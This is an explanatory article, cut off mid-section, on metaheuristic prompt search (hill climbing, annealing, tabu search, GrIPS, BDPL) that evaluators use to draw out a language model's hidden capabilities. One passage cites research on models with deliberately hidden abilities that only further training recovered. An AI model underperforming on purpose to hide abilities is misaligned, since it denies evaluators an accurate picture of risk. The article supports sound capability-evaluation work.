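# Searching for prompts that reveal what a language model can do: metaheuristic methods and their limits

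## What prompt search is and why evaluators use it

Prompt search is an automated way to find wording that makes a language model do better at a task. A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The prompt is the text it starts from. A prompt search edits the prompt, counts how many tasks the model gets right with each version, and keeps the versions that score best. Companies use prompt search to improve their products. Evaluators, who test what a model can do, use it because a model that fails a test under one prompt may pass it under another. A report that a model "cannot" do something may therefore only mean that nobody tried a prompt that works.

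### How wording changes the answer

A prompt usually has an instruction, which describes the task, and sometimes a few worked examples, which show how inputs map to outputs. *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses this division. The question itself comes last. Researchers call a prompt without examples "zero-shot" and one with a few examples "few-shot". Many services also put a system prompt, which contains standing directions, before the user's text. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, and its probabilities for the next token depend on the whole sequence. A change anywhere in the prompt can therefore alter the first word of the answer, which the model then uses to compute the second.

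Even details unrelated to the task can change a model's answers. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that when the date in the system prompt changed, the small model Llama 3.1 8B began its written reasoning with different tokens, and these small differences grew into different final answers. GPT-5.1 receives the current date from OpenAI's servers. With its reasoning mode off, its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, varied by up to 4% over one week in December 2025.

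Punctuation can change scores far more. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters as the separator between worked examples and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" as the separator and 33.0% with "?". The question mark was unusually bad, and most separators came much closer to the best, with an average of 69.3% across all 30 and a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Still, an evaluator who happened to choose "?" would have reported less than half the accuracy the model reached with "@". On a test of common sense, the larger of two Llama models was more sensitive to the separator, with a gap between best and worst of 40 points at 70 billion parameters and 29 points at 8 billion.

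Newer models are still sensitive to instructions, and intuition is a poor guide to which instruction will help. In *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?* (2026), models ranked the sentences of a page and were scored on how well the ranking matched what a crowd of readers had highlighted. Asking outright for the sentences a typical reader would highlight lowered the score of GPT-6 Astra by 0.041 and that of Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.036, even though the instruction sounds like an improvement. For comparison, a combination of several models scored 0.391.

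Scores can also change for reasons other than the prompt. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's score on one part of a rule-reading benchmark rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April, although the model name did not change. A comparison of two prompts therefore means little unless evaluators test both on the same version of the model.

### "Let's think step by step"

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic example of a few words revealing unexpected ability. The researchers placed the sentence "Let's think step by step" where the answer from text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, would begin. The model then wrote out intermediate steps, which the researchers included in a second prompt to get the final answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from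 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, did not change. Earlier work on step-by-step reasoning, or "chain of thought", had relied on worked examples, but this prompt had none.

Kojima and colleagues then compared 16 phrases on MultiArith. Accuracy was 74.5% with "Let's think about this logically" and 57.5% with "Let's think". It was 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel.", about the same as the model's starting score, and fell to 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!". The improvement came from phrases that encourage reasoning, though near-synonyms among them differed by twenty points or more.

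Their results also show that a poorly worded baseline can exaggerate a gain. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some inference, the famous sentence raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But the same model scored 54.3% without the sentence when a plain "The answer is" replaced the original cue for the final answer, so almost none of the apparent 42-point gain came from reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, another test of everyday knowledge, the sentence made accuracy slightly worse.

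Later work narrowed the claim. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, found large benefits from chain of thought mainly in mathematics and logic. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to work through a problem before answering, which makes the request nearly redundant. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that it gave these models marginal gains and made them take 20–80% longer. Evaluators still care about prompts because of the gap this request exposed. Anyone who tested text-davinci-002 with the plain prompt in 2022 would have recorded 18% for a model that could reach 79%.

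### What a single fixed prompt leaves out

A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompts. Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, treats elicitation as a way to avoid underestimating those abilities. Besides prompting, evaluators can give the model tools, let it make several attempts, or train it further on the task. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would.

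Public benchmarks mostly give every model the same prompt, without elicitation. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compares the standard prompt with four alternatives, using six models and seven benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework. The best alternative raised accuracy by about 6 points on average. The small model Qwen3 4B gained 12.6 points, while o3 Mini, the only reasoning model in the group, gained 2.3. On a test of medical calculations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 13 points below o3 Mini with the standard prompt, but marginally above it when each model had its best prompt.

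These figures slightly overstate how well the alternatives perform, since "best" means the highest of several scores on the test questions themselves. Nearly all of the gain came from asking for step-by-step reasoning, which raised the average from 61.4% to 66.2%. Prompt search with two automatic optimisers then raised it to only 66.3%.

In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) optimised the prompt separately for each of five models on eight datasets and compared the models' rankings before and after. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.23, so only about six in ten pairs of models kept their order. They ran each optimisation once, so some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance. They also included no reasoning models, so rankings may change less among current systems.

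### The search problem

Let Ω be the set of all prompts the evaluator allows, and let M be the target model, the one whose abilities are under test. The evaluator also needs n labelled tasks, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ. The score of a prompt p is the model's accuracy on them:

f(p) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ M(p, xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

The bracket counts 1 when the model's answer is correct and 0 when it is not. The aim is to find

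p* = arg max f(p), over all p in Ω

that is, the prompt with the highest score. An evaluation with one fixed prompt p₀ reports f(p₀). This can equal f(p*) but never exceed it, and the difference is what the fixed prompt hides on these n tasks.

Evaluators cannot try every prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁹³, different 20-token prompts. Most are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, 10²⁰ prompts would remain. Scoring each one on 100 tasks at a million requests per second would take more than 300 million years.

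Machine learning programs usually solve large optimisation problems with the gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each number would alter the result, so the program can move all the numbers a little in the right direction. Text is discrete, so it can't be changed by tiny amounts. For example, no word lies a tenth of the way from "think" to "brainstorm". The score also changes in steps, since with 100 tasks f(p) can take only 101 values. One way round this is to replace the prompt's words with continuous vectors, called a "soft prompt", and adjust those by gradient. Prasad, Hase and colleagues (2022) give three objections in *GrIPS*. Gradients take a lot of computation in large models. The resulting vectors may not match any real token, so nobody can read them. And companies that sell access to a model generally don't provide its gradients.

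The last objection depends on what access the evaluator has. An evaluator with white-box access can read or use a model's weights, internal activity or gradients. An evaluator with black-box access can only send text and read the output.

A metaheuristic is a general search method that needs only a way to change a solution and a way to score it, so black-box access is enough. It starts from one or more prompts, scores them, makes new ones from the better ones, and stops when the budget runs out or the scores level off. This takes far fewer requests than trying every possible prompt. With its default settings, GrIPS tries five new prompts in each of at most ten rounds and scores each on 100 tasks, for a total of up to about 5,000 requests. But the evaluator has no practical assurance that the best prompt found is the best possible.

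### From AutoPrompt to Plum

Prompt search began as a way to measure language models. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) wanted to find out what BERT and RoBERTa had learned before being trained for a particular task. They argued that prompting gives a lower bound on what a model "knows", and that a badly built prompt makes that bound artificially low. They rewrote the task as filling in a blank and added a few "trigger" tokens, the same for every input. Their program used the gradient to choose candidates for these tokens, because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted gradually. For each trigger position, it estimated how much every token in the vocabulary would raise the probability of the correct label, ran the model with each of the most promising ones, and kept the best.

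On a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 85.2% with a handwritten prompt to 91.4% with one found by search. That prompt followed each review with the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". The search needed white-box access to the model, and a human reader could learn nothing from the prompt it found.

*GrIPS* searches for prompts without using gradients. Prasad and colleagues cut an ordinary instruction into phrases, then deleted, swapped, paraphrased or re-inserted them, and kept an edited version whenever it beat the current one. In the same year, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *GPS*, used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of prompts and makes new ones from the best. They started from handwritten prompts and made variants, for instance by translating them into another language and back. They scored the prompts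 on only 32 labelled examples per task.

Each of these programs tied one set of edits to one or two search rules. *Plum* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2024) separated the two, so that any metaheuristic could run on any set of edits, and put six algorithms into this common framework: hill climbing, simulated annealing, genetic algorithms with and without crossover, tabu search and harmony search. The paper also lists five requirements for a general method. It should be automatic, because human effort is slow and expensive; discrete, because commercial models accept only text; black-box, so that it works on models whose internals are inaccessible; gradient-free, to save memory and time; and interpretable, so that researchers can see why a prompt works and reuse the idea.

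Evaluators can check the first four properties by looking at the method, but interpretability is not guaranteed. A discrete prompt is always made of readable words, but they may not make sense together, as in AutoPrompt's film-review prompt. Prasad and colleagues also found that their edits sometimes made an instruction incoherent while improving accuracy. Evaluators have another reason to want legible prompts: they need to check that the search has not inserted the answer.

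### Two questions for the evaluator

Suppose a search finds a prompt that raises a model's score on a task from 20% to 70%. This shows that the model can produce the correct answers without any change to its weights, but the prompt may have supplied a method that the model would not have found alone. Part of the score may also be due to luck, because the search picked the highest-scoring prompt from many candidates.

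A search that finds nothing does not prove that the model lacks an ability. Fifty candidates are a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and there may be some abilities that no prompt can reveal. *The elicitation game* describes tests on models with deliberately hidden abilities. Prompting recovered the abilities on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task only further training did. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* argues that before developers can treat prompting results as a limit on what a model can do, they have to make the case that they have adequately listed the ways in which the model might underperform when prompted.

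## Setting up a search: model access, starting prompt, edits and score

Before running a search algorithm, the evaluator has to choose the level of access to the target model, the starting prompt, the allowed edits and the scoring method. These choices determine which prompts the search could find, and the algorithm then selects which of them to try. In the code that Pan and colleagues released for *Plum*, the example commands for the different algorithms use the same kind of starting prompt, the same limit on rounds and the same number of candidates per round, and differ in little more than the algorithm's name.

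### What access each method needs

The searches that need the least access to the model only send it text and read its replies. An edit-based search such as GrIPS changes the words of one prompt, and a population search such as a genetic algorithm does the same to many prompts at once. Both need only a score for each version, which the evaluator can get by comparing the model's written answers with the correct ones.

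Even these searches have sometimes used more than the model's written output. Prasad and colleagues read the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) that the model gave to each permitted label, such as "yes" or "no", and took the most probable label as its prediction. This saves the evaluator from deciding whether "Yes, probably" counts as "yes". But the model writes nothing before it answers, so this scoring misses the benefit of prompts that make it reason first, such as "Let's think step by step". An evaluator testing a reasoning model should let it write, then extract the answer from the text.

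BDPL, the method that Diao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models*, introduced, is harder to place, because it uses a gradient without having access to the model's own. It puts a row of tokens in front of the input, 50 of them in the main experiments. For each position it keeps a table with the probability of choosing each of 100 candidate tokens. In each round it draws several complete prompts from these tables, runs the model with each one and computes a loss, a number that is lower when the model's predictions are better. Tokens from prompts with a below-average loss become more likely, and tokens from the other prompts become less likely. For position i, the program computes

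gᵢ = 1/(I − 1) · Σₖ (Lₖ − L̄) · ∇ log P(tᵢₖ)

and moves the table a small step in the opposite direction. Here I is the number of prompts drawn, Lₖ is the loss of prompt k, L̄ is the average loss, and P(tᵢₖ) is the probability that the table gave to the token in position i of that prompt. If two prompts have losses of 0.4 and 0.8, the average is 0.6, so tokens that appear only in the first prompt gain probability at the expense of those that appear only in the second.

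The gradient in this formula involves only BDPL's own tables, so the model can stay on a company's servers. Diao and colleagues ran the method on GPT-3 through OpenAI's service. They mainly used cross-entropy as the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. They also tried hinge loss, which penalises the model unless the correct label beats the others by a set margin. An evaluator can't compute either loss from a written answer alone, so BDPL as published needs output probabilities as well as text. The formula would also work with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, but many prompts would then tie, and the tables don't change when all the prompts in a round tie.

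Black-box tuning (BBT) searches over soft prompts, which are continuous vectors that can stand in for words. It uses an evolution strategy, which tries random variations and moves towards the better ones. The method is called black-box because it uses no gradients, but the evaluator still has to feed vectors into the model. Services such as GPT-3's accept only text, so Diao and colleagues could not include BBT in their GPT-3 tests.

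Methods that use the model's gradients need access to its weights. AutoPrompt uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens. PEZ, a later method, keeps a continuous vector for each position but computes the gradient using the nearest real token, so the search ends with a prompt of ordinary tokens.

| Method | What the evaluator sends | What the evaluator needs back | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
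| GrIPS and the algorithms in Plum | Text | Text | Any text service |
| BDPL | Text | Probabilities of the possible answers | A text service that returns probabilities |
| BBT | Vectors in place of words | Probabilities of the possible answers | A service that accepts vectors, or the evaluator's own machine |
| AutoPrompt, PEZ | Tokens | Gradients | The evaluator's own machine, with the model's weights |

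The label "white-box" can be misleading in this literature. Pan and colleagues use it for some of their experiments because they ran a GPT-2 model locally and had its weights. Their searches never used its gradients, so for a capability evaluation they were black-box searches. Their code lets the user switch between GPT2-XL and several GPT-3 models by changing a single option, with the same search commands.

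More access does not guarantee a better prompt. Diao and colleagues compared the methods on eleven datasets using RoBERTa-large, whose weights are public, with only a few labelled examples per class. AutoPrompt averaged 40.8, BBT 43.1 and BDPL 45.8, while the best method that trained soft prompts by gradient averaged 45.9. Diao and colleagues suggest that the white-box methods overfitted, picking up quirks of the few examples they had. BDPL is their own method, so the smaller differences deserve some caution. Retraining all of the model's weights gave 51.5, well above every kind of prompt search.

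### The starting prompt

Pan and colleagues' example commands use a "task-agnostic" starting prompt, which works for any classification task because it doesn't describe a specific one. It tells the model that it will receive a task and should read it carefully, then answer with one of the listed labels. Prasad and colleagues had used such a prompt in their work on GrIPS, alongside task-specific prompts that explain what to do.

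The difference can be large. Suppose the task is to judge whether a passage contains offensive language, and the input is just the passage. A task-specific prompt specifies what to look for, but with the task-agnostic prompt the model receives a passage and the labels "yes" and "no", and has to infer the question. A low score would then be very weak evidence about whether the model can recognise offensive language.

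A vague starting prompt also makes the search look more successful than it is. If the vague prompt scores 50% and the search ends at 65%, the gain is 15 points. But if an evaluator could have scored 64% by describing the task in one plain sentence, the search added only one point. Kojima and colleagues' StrategyQA result had the same problem.

*Plum* was meant to compare algorithms, and a task-agnostic starting prompt is reasonable for that purpose. It gives every algorithm the same room for improvement and doesn't have to be written by hand for each task. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do should instead start with a serious attempt at a good prompt, or better, with several that take different approaches. The starting prompt matters even more when the permitted edits can't take the search far from it.

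### How GrIPS edits a prompt

An evaluator first has to decide which part of the prompt the search may change. The example commands for *Plum* all use a mode called "Instruction Only", which leaves out worked examples. Other methods choose the instruction and examples together, sometimes from a fixed pool of each. Cui and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of optimising the instruction first and then adding examples at random. An instruction that works well alone may not be the best one to use with those examples.

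GrIPS edits an instruction by moving whole phrases around. It begins with a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and uses the result to cut the instruction into phrases. Take the instruction "Read the passage and answer the question with yes or no." A parser might divide it like this:

Read the passage | and | answer the question | with yes or no

GrIPS can then make four kinds of edit. "Delete" removes a phrase, which can produce "Read the passage and answer the question." "Swap" exchanges two phrases, which can produce "Answer the question and read the passage with yes or no." "Paraphrase" uses a separate model to reword a phrase, which might change "answer the question" to "respond to the question". "Add" inserts a phrase between two others or at either end of the prompt.

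The "add" edit in GrIPS can only put back phrases that were deleted in earlier rounds, so at the start of the search it has nothing to add. If GrIPS deletes "with yes or no" in the first round and keeps that version, it can restore those words later, possibly in a different place. The edit can undo a mistaken deletion, but it can't introduce an idea that wasn't in the original instruction.

### Neighbourhood and reachable set

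The neighbourhood of a prompt is the set of all prompts that one permitted edit can produce. The four-phrase instruction has four possible deletions and six possible swaps. If the paraphrasing model offers three new wordings for each phrase, there are also 12 paraphrases. With no phrases to add back, the neighbourhood has 4 + 6 + 12 = 22 prompts. A round of ten candidates would test fewer than half of them.

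The neighbourhood changes as the search moves. After GrIPS deletes "with yes or no", three phrases remain, allowing three deletions, three swaps and nine paraphrases. GrIPS can also put the deleted phrase back in any of four places. That makes 19 neighbours, one of which is the original instruction.

The reachable set is larger, because it contains every prompt that any sequence of permitted edits can make. Leaving paraphrases aside, it consists of every selection of the four phrases in every order:

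4 + (4 × 3) + (4 × 3 × 2) + (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 64 prompts

With three alternative wordings for each phrase, the total rises to 7,888, assuming that the phrase boundaries stay fixed and the model always generates the same three. All 7,888 prompts are built from the eleven-word instruction's four phrases or their alternative wordings. None includes an instruction to reason step by step or a hint about how to find the answer in the passage. A GrIPS search that started from this instruction would have almost no chance of finding the phrase that greatly raised text-davinci-002's arithmetic scores.

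A longer starting prompt makes many more prompts reachable, but they all still draw on the phrases it contains. Twenty phrases, for example, can be selected and ordered in more than 6 × 10¹⁸ ways, even before any paraphrasing. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method, noting that their edits can't add significantly new information. Paraphrasing can introduce a new idea, as when a model rewords "answer carefully" as "think before you answer", and repeated paraphrasing could drift further. But a paraphrasing model is meant to preserve meaning, so an evaluator can't rely on it to add ideas.

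GrIPS can reach only a limited set of prompts, so its failure to improve a vague instruction shows only that the rearrangements it tried didn't help. The same limit gives the evaluator some reassurance when the search succeeds, because its edits had little ability to add the solution to the prompt.

Making several edits at once could let a search move directly to a prompt that it would otherwise reach only through a worse one, but it would not enlarge the set of prompts the search can eventually reach. The example commands for *Plum* make one edit per candidate. With two, each prompt would have far more neighbours.

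Enlarging that set requires a new source of words. BDPL can place any of its 100 candidate tokens in each of 50 positions, which allows 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, prompts. The candidates are words and short phrases that recur in the task's training examples. Diao and colleagues kept the list to between 50 and 200 entries because longer lists made the optimisation unstable and sometimes stopped it from converging.

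The prompts that BDPL found are also hard to interpret. In one example, the model correctly judged whether a sentence was grammatically acceptable after the words "as time game second family group company take full at way". Diao and colleagues argue that forcing prompts to make sense could remove information that helps the model. That may be true, but an evaluator who reads such a prompt can't tell what it contributes. Another option is to have a language model write the new prompts. It can add methods and facts that the starting prompt lacked while keeping the text readable.

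### Choosing the score

Scoring prompts by accuracy can reward a useless prompt when one answer is much more common than the others. If the correct answer is "no" for 80 of 100 tasks and "yes" for the other 20, a prompt that makes the model always answer "no" scores 80% without showing that the model can tell the two kinds of task apart.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this. It computes accuracy separately for each correct answer and then takes the average:

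balanced accuracy = (1/K) · Σ꜀ (tasks in class c answered correctly / tasks in class c)

where K is the number of classes, here two. The prompt that always produces "no" gets 100% of one class and 0% of the other, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. That is what a coin toss would be expected to score.

Prasad and colleagues added a second term to reward varied answers. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of answers is spread:

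score = balanced accuracy + 10 · H, with H = −Σ꜀ q꜀ · ln q꜀

Here q꜀ is the share of the model's answers that fall in class c, correct or not. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and about 0.69 if it gives two answers equally often, which adds 6.9 points to the score when balanced accuracy is in percentage points.

The term helps when the model has got stuck on one label. A prompt that makes it answer "no" every time and one that makes it guess at random both have a balanced accuracy of about 50%, but the second may be easier to improve, because the model is at least producing both answers. The entropy term breaks the tie in its favour. It can also mislead, as these three invented prompts show on the same 100 tasks:

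| What the model does with the prompt | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Entropy term | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 80% | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Answers "yes" 10 times, always correctly | 90% | 75.0 | 3.3 | 78.3 |
| Answers "yes" 50 times, 17 of them correctly | 64% | 71.9 | 6.9 | 78.8 |

The search would choose the last prompt, although it is worse than the second on both kinds of accuracy. The entropy term guides the search, and the evaluator should leave it out when reporting what the model achieved. The term also has no obvious use outside classification. For example, a model that writes computer programs will give a different answer to nearly every task anyway.

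Accuracy also does not measure progress that falls short of a correct answer. On 20 examples, it moves in steps of five percentage points. An edit might raise the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 40% on a task where a wrong answer still has 60%. Accuracy would not change, but cross-entropy on that task would fall from 2.30 to 0.92. When every candidate scores zero, accuracy gives the search no way to choose between them.

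There is little evidence on how much such graded scores help. In an additional experiment with GrIPS by Prasad and colleagues, a score based on cross-entropy gained 1.4 points at about 1.5 times the cost. Diao and colleagues found that their two graded losses worked about equally well overall. Hinge loss did better than cross-entropy on three datasets and worse on a fourth. Neither result shows that partial credit would help a current model on a difficult task, where it could help most.

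Cross-entropy requires access to the model's output probabilities, but many tasks allow partial credit from text alone. If a program passes six of ten tests, the evaluator can give it 0.6, and a model that completes three stages of a five-stage task can get credit for three. But the search may then favor prompts that do well only on the easy parts. A prompt that reliably gets a model through the first three stages may score higher than one that occasionally gets it through all five, though an evaluator of dangerous capabilities would care more about the second. One solution is to guide the search with partial credit but record complete successes separately, so that a prompt with even one complete success is not overlooked.

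### Cost and early stopping

The number of model calls follows from four settings:

model calls = B × m × T × n

T is the number of rounds, m is the number of candidates per round and n is the number of examples used to score each candidate. B is the number of prompts that the search keeps and edits in parallel, which is 1 in the basic version of GrIPS. The example commands for *Plum* allow 50 rounds of 10 candidates and set a "batch size" of 20. Taking that as the number of scoring examples, a full search needs

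1 × 10 × 50 × 20 = 10,000 model calls

plus 20 to score the starting prompt. BDPL works on a similar scale. Diao and colleagues allowed 8,000 calls in their comparison on RoBERTa-large, and in their tests of different budgets on GPT-3, every version levelled off within 12,000.

With a budget of 10,000 calls, the evaluator can test 500 candidates on 20 examples each or 100 candidates on 100 examples each. The second option gives less noisy scores but covers fewer prompts. The size of the search space also matters. With few calls, Diao and colleagues got better results from 50-token prompts than from 75-token ones, and the gap narrowed as the budget grew. Cui and colleagues describe methods that save calls by training a small model to predict how well a prompt will score, then testing only the promising prompts on the target model.

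Calls also vary in price. Diao and colleagues spent $3.20 training and testing BDPL with the smallest GPT-3 model and $161.50 with the largest. Putting worked examples in the prompt, without any search, cost $206.10 with the largest model because the examples made every request longer. With a reasoning model, most of the expense can come from the answers. If the model writes 5,000 tokens per call, a search of 10,000 calls produces 50 million tokens.

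Most searches don't have to use their full budget. The usual rule for stopping early ends the search after a set number of rounds in a row without an improvement, called the "patience". The example commands for *Plum* set it to 7. If no candidate beats the starting prompt, the search stops after seven rounds and about 1,400 calls. If the last improvement comes in round 5, it stops after round 12 and about 2,400 calls.

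Stopping a search after a set number of rounds without improvement, called its patience, saves money but can end the search too soon. Suppose that 2% of a prompt's neighbours are better than the prompt itself, and that the search tests ten random neighbours in each round. With a patience of seven rounds, the chance of stopping without finding a better prompt is 0.98⁷⁰, or about 24%, even though better prompts are a single edit away. With a patience of two rounds, the chance is about 67%. An evaluator who reports that a search found no improvement should therefore say how many candidates it tested, which may be far fewer than its settings allowed.

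## The search algorithms, step by step

Every search in this section repeatedly changes a prompt, scores the result, and decides which prompt to change next. *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics* (Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum, 2026) describes this loop with two replaceable parts, one that produces a new solution and one that decides whether to accept it. The algorithms in *Plum* all use the edits from GrIPS and differ mainly in which new prompts they accept and how many earlier prompts they keep.

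### A toy problem with nine prompts

The differences are easiest to see on a problem small enough to write out in full. This example starts with the instruction "Read the passage and answer the question with yes or no." Each edit can only replace one of the two verbs. "Read" can become "Study" or "Check", and "answer" can become "settle" or "decide", which makes nine possible prompts, including the original. The scores below are invented and show how many of 100 tasks the model gets right with each prompt.

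| | … answer | … settle | … decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Read …** | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| **Study …** | 65 | 63 | 59 |
| **Check …** | 61 | 64 | 71 |

Each prompt has four neighbours, two in its row and two in its column. The search starts from "Read … answer", which scores 60. The best prompt, "Check … decide", scores 71 and is two edits away. Unless stated otherwise, each round tests two neighbours picked at random. A real search similarly tests ten candidates from a far larger neighbourhood.

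### Hill climbing

Hill climbing keeps one prompt and replaces it only when a candidate scores higher:

```
current = starting prompt
repeat for up to 50 rounds:
    make 10 candidates by editing current
    score all 10
    best = highest-scoring candidate
    if score(best) > score(current):
        current = best
    else if patience has run out:
        stop
return current
```

GrIPS is an example of this method. Pan and colleagues fixed some bugs in the released GrIPS code and built Plum's hill climbing on it.

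Suppose round 1 of the toy search tests "Study … answer" (65) and "Read … settle" (57), and the search moves to "Study … answer". Its four neighbours score 60, 61, 63 and 59, so no single edit can improve it. The search has reached a local optimum, a prompt that scores higher than all its neighbours but not higher than every other prompt in the reachable set. It stays there until it reaches its patience limit.

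The search could have reached 71 with a different draw in round 1. If it had tested "Read … settle" and "Read … decide", it would have moved to "Read … decide" (62), from which the only possible improvement is to 71. If it runs for enough rounds, hill climbing reaches 71 with probability 4/9 in this problem and gets stuck at 65 with probability 5/9. If it tested all four neighbours in every round, it would always get stuck at 65, because it would always take the large gain in round 1. Testing more candidates per round can therefore make the final result worse.

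The simplest remedy is to run the search again with different random choices. Three independent runs would find the 71-point prompt with probability 1 − (5/9)³, or 83%, using up to three times the computation. Another remedy is to make two edits per candidate, as Plum's experiments sometimes did, so that the search could go directly from "Study … answer" to "Check … decide".

With real prompts, hill climbing may reach its patience limit before it finds even a local optimum. It also rejects ties, so when the score set has only 20 examples, it will often discard an edit that truly helps by one or two points because the measured score doesn't change.

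A lucky score causes a lasting problem because hill climbing stores the score of its current prompt and never measures it again. If a prompt whose true accuracy is 60% happens to score 70% on the examples, the search will reject every later candidate that scores 65%, including those whose true accuracy is above 60%.

With a patience of 7, Plum's pseudocode stops at the eighth failed round in a row instead of the usual seventh, so an evaluator who copies it should expect one extra round of model calls.

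### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing can leave a local optimum because it sometimes accepts a worse prompt. The name comes from metalworking, where slow cooling lets the atoms in a hot metal settle into a more orderly arrangement. The search has a "temperature", T, which starts high and falls. When a candidate scores lower than the current prompt, the search accepts it with probability

P(accept) = exp((new score − old score) / T)

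The difference is negative, so the result lies between 0 and 1. Large losses are less likely to pass than small ones, and every loss becomes less likely to pass as T falls. The loop is the same as for hill climbing except for the condition:

```
    if score(best) > score(current)
       or random number from 0 to 1 <= exp((score(best) - score(current)) / T):
        current = best
```

The change is so small that in the code that Pan and colleagues released, the command for annealing is the hill-climbing command with one option added. Plum's default temperature in round i is

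T(i) = 10 · exp(−i/5)

which falls by about 18% per round. In round 1 the temperature is 8.19, so the search accepts a loss of two percentage points with probability exp(−2/8.19), or 0.78. By round 10 the temperature is 1.35 and the probability is 0.23. By round 20 it is about 1 in 55,000.

These figures assume that the scoring program reports 65% as 65. Many programs report it as 0.65, which turns a loss of two points into a loss of 0.02. The same schedule then behaves very differently:

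| Round | Temperature | Chance of accepting a two-point loss, scores from 0 to 100 | Chance of accepting the same loss, scores from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.19 | 0.78 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 3.68 | 0.58 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 0.23 | 0.985 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.00002 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.025 | practically 0 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.003 | practically 0 | 0.003 |

Dividing the scores by 100 has the same effect as multiplying the temperature by 100, which delays the cooling by 5 × ln 100, or about 23 rounds. In round 10, the search would accept even a loss of 50 points with probability 0.69. It would still choose the best of its ten candidates each round, but would then move to it almost regardless of its score. An evaluator who reuses a published schedule should first check which scale the scoring program uses.

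In the toy problem, suppose annealing has also moved to "Study … answer" in round 1. In round 2 it tests "Study … settle" (63) and "Read … answer" (60). The better of these scores two points less than the current prompt, and annealing accepts it with probability 0.74. If it does, and then finds "Check … settle" (64) in round 3 and "Check … decide" in round 4, it reaches a score of 71.

The search may not stay there. Suppose round 5 tests "Check … settle" (64) and "Read … decide" (62). The search will accept the seven-point loss with probability 0.15, or 0.98 if the scores run from 0 to 1. Plum's pseudocode for annealing returns the current prompt, so if the search accepted the loss and the budget then ran out, it would return the 64-point prompt and lose the better one. Chacón Sartori and colleagues' loop avoids this by storing the best solution so far separately from the current one. This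 takes one extra variable and no extra model calls, and an evaluator should always add it.

Plum's version also differs from classical annealing, which proposes one random neighbour at a time. Plum scores ten candidates and applies the acceptance rule only to the best of them. At least one of the ten will usually be better than the current prompt while improvements are easy to find, so the temperature matters mostly once they become scarce.

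Small score sets limit the temperature's effect. With 20 examples, the smallest possible loss in accuracy is five percentage points, which the search accepts with probability 0.54 in round 1, 0.26 in round 5 and 0.02 in round 10. After about ten rounds, it hardly ever accepts a lower-scoring prompt. But it always accepts a tie, because exp(0) is 1 at any temperature, so it can still move among prompts with equal scores, one of which may have a better neighbour. Each accepted candidate also resets the patience counter, so annealing tends to run longer and use more compute than hill climbing.

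An evaluator can fit the schedule to the task by deciding how often the search should accept a typical loss. To accept a loss of d points with probability a, the temperature must be

T = d / ln(1/a)

The search accepts a five-point loss with a probability of one half at a temperature of 7.2 and 1% at a temperature of 1.1. The temperature can then fall from 7.2 to 1.1 over however many rounds are available. Plum's default schedule would suit a ten-round search poorly, since it would still accept nearly a quarter of two-point losses in the last round.

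### Tabu search

Annealing can take a step down and undo it in the next round. In the toy problem, the best neighbour of "Study … settle" (63) is "Study … answer" (65), the local optimum that the search has just left. A random draw of two neighbours includes it half the time, and the search then goes straight back. Tabu search prevents this with a list of recent prompts to which it may not return:

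```
current = best_seen = starting prompt
tabu = [starting prompt]
repeat for up to 50 rounds:
    make 10 candidates by editing current
    score them, and discard any that are in tabu
    current = highest-scoring candidate left
    add current to tabu, and keep only the latest 5 entries
    if score(current) > score(best_seen):
        best_seen = current
    else if patience has run out:
        stop
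return best_seen
```

Tabu search has no temperature. It moves to the best permitted candidate every round, even if that candidate is worse than the current prompt.

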